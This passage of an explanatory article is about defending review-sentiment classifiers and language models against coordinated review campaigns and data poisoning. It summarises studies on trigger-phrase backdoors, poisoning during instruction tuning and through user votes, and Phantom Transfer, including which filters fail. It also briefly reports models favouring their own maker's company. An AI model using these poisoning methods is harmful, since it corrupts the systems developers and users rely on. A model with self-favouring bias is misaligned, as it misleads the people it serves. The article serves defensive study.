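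Exceeding the guaranteed number may not change the prediction, because most added reviews won't flip a classifier's vote. But splitting the data at random gives little protection against a campaign concentrated on one film. In the *Salt Road* example, 2,000 campaign reviews spread over 1,000 parts would reach about 865 of them. Across the parts, campaign reviews would outnumber honest reviews of the film by about ten to one, as they do in the undivided data.

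### Splitting the data by item

The developer could instead put all reviews of the same film in the same part. Nobody seems to have tested this against a review bomb, so what follows is inferred from how the vote works.

The same proof works if the hash uses the film's identification number on the site instead of the review's text. A campaign confined to *The Salt Road* then changes only one part, and so at most one vote, whether it posts 2,000 reviews or 20,000. Simultaneous campaigns of any size against 199 films would not change the result of a 700 to 300 vote. Nor would adding any 199 reviews, to any films, because each review still affects only one part.

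None of the other 999 classifiers trains on reviews of the film. If they had learned ordinary words as well as the model in the earlier logistic regression example, they would all vote "positive" on a favourable review of the film, and the one trained on the campaign's reviews would probably vote "negative". Honest reviews of the film also affect only one vote, which matters if the task is to predict star ratings.

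The protection weakens when a campaign covers many items. A protest against a studio with 60 games could change 60 votes, which at worst would narrow a 700–300 vote to 640–360. Someone could exceed the guarantee by posting one false review on each of 200 products. Sequels, special editions and versions for different consoles often have separate pages, so the classifier's developer would need to put their reviews in the same part. Hostile reviews on other films' pages could also mention *The Salt Road* and spread the campaign to other parts.

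Paid praise spread over thousands of products would reach most parts. Splitting by account instead has the same weaknesses as other per-account limits. *PORE* (2023) offers a related guarantee for recommender systems, the programs that suggest products to users. The limit is on the number of fake users rather than the number of ratings, so each fake user may give any ratings.

Splitting by item probably reduces accuracy more than splitting by review, because each classifier learns from fewer different items. With 1,000 parts, each classifier would have about 25 of the IMDB training reviews, perhaps all of the same film, and could easily mistake a character's name for a sign of praise. The parts would also be uneven in size. All 49,001 labelled English reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*, for example, would go into one part and together contribute one vote.

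Training 1,000 classifiers can be quick because each has little data. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 label-only CIFAR-10 classifiers took about 20 seconds each, or five and a half hours in total on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent on their shared features. For text, using the classifiers is more demanding than training them. A thousand separate copies of BERT, with about 110 million weights each, would take roughly 440 gigabytes of storage, and every new review would have to pass through all of them. If the classifiers shared one pretrained BERT and each added only a final layer with one weight for each of BERT's 768 outputs, the review would pass through BERT once, and the 1,000 final layers would have fewer than a million weights in total.

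## What changes with large language models and user feedback?

A developer can avoid training on ratings by asking a large language model whether a review is positive or negative. A campaign on a review site then cannot directly change the classifier. But the model learned from web text that may include the same reviews, and companies also train such models on votes from their users.

### Asking a model instead of training one

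Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, asked three leading models of early 2026 to classify Amazon reviews in one word, "positive" or "negative". They used 250 positive and 250 negative reviews in each of two languages. They took the labels from star ratings and left out three-star reviews. They compared these models with mDeBERTa, a much smaller model that also had no training on review labels. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the rating.

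| Model | French, positive | French, negative | Japanese, positive | Japanese, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| mDeBERTa | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 84.4% |

In French, the three large models disagreed with the rating mostly on positive reviews. Between 67 and 79 percent of the positive reviews where they disagreed contained words such as "but", "problem" or "unfortunately". Rajiv and colleagues count these disagreements as errors by the models, which they say gave too much weight to complaints from satisfied customers. In some cases, the label may not fit the text, as with the positive scores film critics gave in reviews that were mostly complaints. The researchers read the reviews themselves, but informally. The sample is also small, and the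 best and worst of the three models differ by only seven positive French reviews.

A prompted model avoids the main risk described so far. If campaigners post 2,000 one-star reviews that praise *The Salt Road*, the model still classifies the next favourable review the same way, because nobody trains it on those labels. The developer loses some of this protection if they put labelled reviews from the site into the prompt as examples.

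The campaign can still distort whatever the developer uses the model's labels for. If thousands of people post insulting reviews of a game, the model will correctly label them negative, and a chart of customer opinion based on those labels will show the effect of the campaign as clearly as the star ratings did.

Prompting also works less well for finer distinctions. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison across 26 datasets in which prompted models did satisfactorily on simple sentiment tasks but lagged behind small fine-tuned models on complex ones. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) quotes 2023 accuracy figures of 52.4 percent with prompting and 65.6 percent with fine-tuning for predicting the exact number of stars on Yelp. Newer models would probably do better. But whether a lamp with a broken hinge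 loses one star or three depends partly on the habits of a site's users, and a model can learn those only from ratings. A developer who wants to predict stars therefore has a reason to go back to training on user ratings, which coordinated campaigns can manipulate.

### What a model already associates with a name

A product's name can affect a language model's output even if the developer using the model has done no training of their own. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. They asked seven models, in six languages, what sentiment each sentence expressed towards the person named. Changing the name altered some answers for every model in every language, although the correct answer never depended on the name. Larger models showed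 stronger biases.

In a later audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of 1,200 companies in sentences about sentiment, financial risk, legal violations and product quality. They measured how many standard deviations each company's result was from the average across companies for the same sentence. Google scored highest, at +0.82, and Microsoft scored +0.69. Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, scored lowest, at −0.59. TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28, which the researchers suggest may reflect coverage of the disaster in the training data.

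These scores don't measure how many labels a name would change. If a model's probabilities barely change from one name to the next, the standard deviation is tiny, so a company can score 0.8 standard deviations above the average with almost no difference in probability. The audit also covered only models with public weights, and neither study tested films or games. A game known mainly for a scandal could plausibly acquire a bad association in the same way, both from the reviews and from press reports about the review bomb.

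Other studies found related biases, though they did not test review labels. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured similar brands regardless of the question or who was supposedly asking it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models given a cue about their identity associated the company behind that identity, and its chief executive, more strongly with "good". A developer who uses a company's model to classify reviews of that company's products should probably check for this bias.

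The title-swapping test described earlier works just as well on a prompted model. Masking is even easier, since the developer only has to change the text sent to the model. In the 2025 study, replacing politicians' names with invented ones made answers more consistent and usually raised accuracy slightly, though some inconsistency remained.

### False examples in a language model's training data

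Many developers fine-tune language models on examples of instructions and good answers, and some of those examples come from users. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) extended the earlier attack on a Bond film to these models. They trained models on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 examples each, and added 100 false examples that mentioned James Bond. They then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training.

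When negative texts were falsely labelled positive, the main model classified 92.8 percent of negative test texts about Bond as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. In the opposite direction, which is closer to a review bomb, the error rate was 81 percent. The false association also spread to tasks such as detecting threats, so one contaminated dataset can affect uses unrelated to reviews.

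Wan and colleagues also tried positive texts with correct labels. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much less harm consistent reviews do than contradictory ones:

| Examples added | Label | Negative texts about Bond classified as positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | contradicts the text | 92.8% |
| 100 | fits the text | 55.6% |
| 200 | fits the text | 71.6% |
| 400 | fits the text | 77.6% |

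Consistent examples did less damage, as expected from the arithmetic for logistic regression, but 55.6 percent is still a lot. The comparison probably overstates the harm from an ordinary campaign, because the researchers selected texts that were only mildly positive, and a model should learn more about a name from these than from open praise or open hostility.

Both of the simple defences they tried lowered accuracy on ordinary texts. Removing the 6.3 percent of training examples with the highest loss took out half of the false ones. Retraining on the rest cut the error rate to 35.2 percent but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the error rate to 21.4 percent but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The filter's success also depended on when the losses were measured. With losses from a model trained for six passes, catching half of the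 false examples would have meant discarding more than half of the dataset.

### 250 documents

In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge collection of web text, to which any one person contributes very little. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether this makes pretraining safer. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for larger models. They added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random gibberish.

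With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but with 100, none learned to do this. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

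Anthropic describes the main experiment as one with simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors". It doesn't show that 250 reviews can change how a model classifies the sentiment of texts about a film. Only the attacker uses the secret trigger, so the clean documents contain no examples that would weaken the association the model learns. But a film's title also appears in honest reviews and articles, which can offset the campaign's reviews.

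In the naive Bayes example, 250 hostile reviews would lower the weight of *The Salt Road*'s title from +0.85 to about −0.79. For a film with a hundred times as many honest reviews, in the same proportions, the weight would fall only to +0.81. Adding a million reviews of other films to the dataset would hardly change either result. The number of false examples needed can therefore stay constant as a dataset grows, but only if the number of honest texts about the target doesn't grow too. Obscure products are closer to the experiment's conditions than famous ones.

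### Votes from users

An early public case of users manipulating a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay therefore counts as the target of a coordinated campaign, but it is a doubtful example of manipulated training data. Some of the worst posts repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a technical account of how much Tay learned from its conversations. Users also weren't supplying labels.

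Votes on a chatbot's answers are labels. Developers often use them to train a reward model, a text classifier that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

with the same function σ as in the lamp example. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the estimate is 73 percent. As with a wrong star rating, a false vote for B then moves the scores further than an honest vote for A, in this case almost three times as far. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, so errors in the reward model can change what it writes. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the votes.

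According to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), developers have widely regarded this use of ordinary users' votes as low-risk. They expected honest votes to outweigh malicious ones and the training to affect mainly tone and style. Users also can't write the answers they vote on. Earlier experiments on poisoned preferences had mostly changed style or planted trigger phrases, or assumed an attacker who could write both the question and the answer.

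Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who could only ask questions and vote. The user's questions sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, which the user then upvoted. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, directly on the votes. Each question in their multiple-choice tests offered one sound answer and one false or insecure one.

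| What the false votes supported | Bad answer chosen before | Bad answer chosen after | Open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5% | 51–65% | Little change |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little change |
| Insecure program code | Not stated | 53% | 60% insecure |

The model's score on a standard test of general ability stayed about the same. Diluting the false examples gave little protection. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time.

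The open-ended results are more relevant to how people use chatbots, and they show a much weaker effect on facts. Even when half of 10,000 examples were false, only 16 percent of open-ended answers repeated the falsehood. The 53 percent for code is barely above the 50 percent expected from random choice, although the 60 percent in open-ended programming is harder to dismiss. Hillel and colleagues also report comparable effects from a second training method, DPO, but their figure for it in the multiple-choice test is only 11 percent. The experiment shows that a few hundred votes can change a small model's behavior, but it doesn't show that a campaign has done this to a commercial model.

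Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies filter such votes. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and say they contacted the major providers. A provider can see which account cast each vote and when, so it could look for bursts of votes and for accounts that vote together. But votes are usually private, so outside researchers can't examine a suspected campaign as they did with the reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*. And if only one user rates each answer, there are no other ratings of that answer to compare the vote with.

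### Phantom Transfer

The cleaning methods described earlier look for examples that are wrong or unusual. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dataset can shift a model's attitude towards a named entity even when its individual examples look harmless. A language model instructed to favour an entity wrote short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed those that referred to the entity. Models trained on the rest, including models from other companies, still became much more likely to name the entity as their favourite. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

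The researchers tested 11 dataset-level defences, and none reliably stopped the effect. The main filters flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked and which entity it favoured. After filtering with that information, GPT-4.1 still named the target in 22 to 66 percent of its answers about favourites, compared with 33 to 80 percent when the researchers removed examples at random. Having another model reword every answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. One classifier trained on real poisoned examples eliminated the effect for Stalin, but not for the other three targets.

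This would be hard to reproduce in a campaign on a review site. In most of the experiments every training example was poisoned, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas in the 250-document study it depended on their absolute number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Draganov and colleagues also measured stated favourites, and didn't test whether a model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country would classify a complaint about the country as praise.

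The result matters more to a developer who replaces suspicious ratings with text or labels from another language model. That model may pass on an attitude that the developer can't see by reading the examples, so the developer also has to test the finished classifier. Direct questions exposed the simpler version of Phantom Transfer. An automated judge flagged every set of answers from the affected model as odd, but it also flagged 30 percent of the sets from an unaffected model. The questions were much less effective if the attitude appeared only when a particular subject came up.
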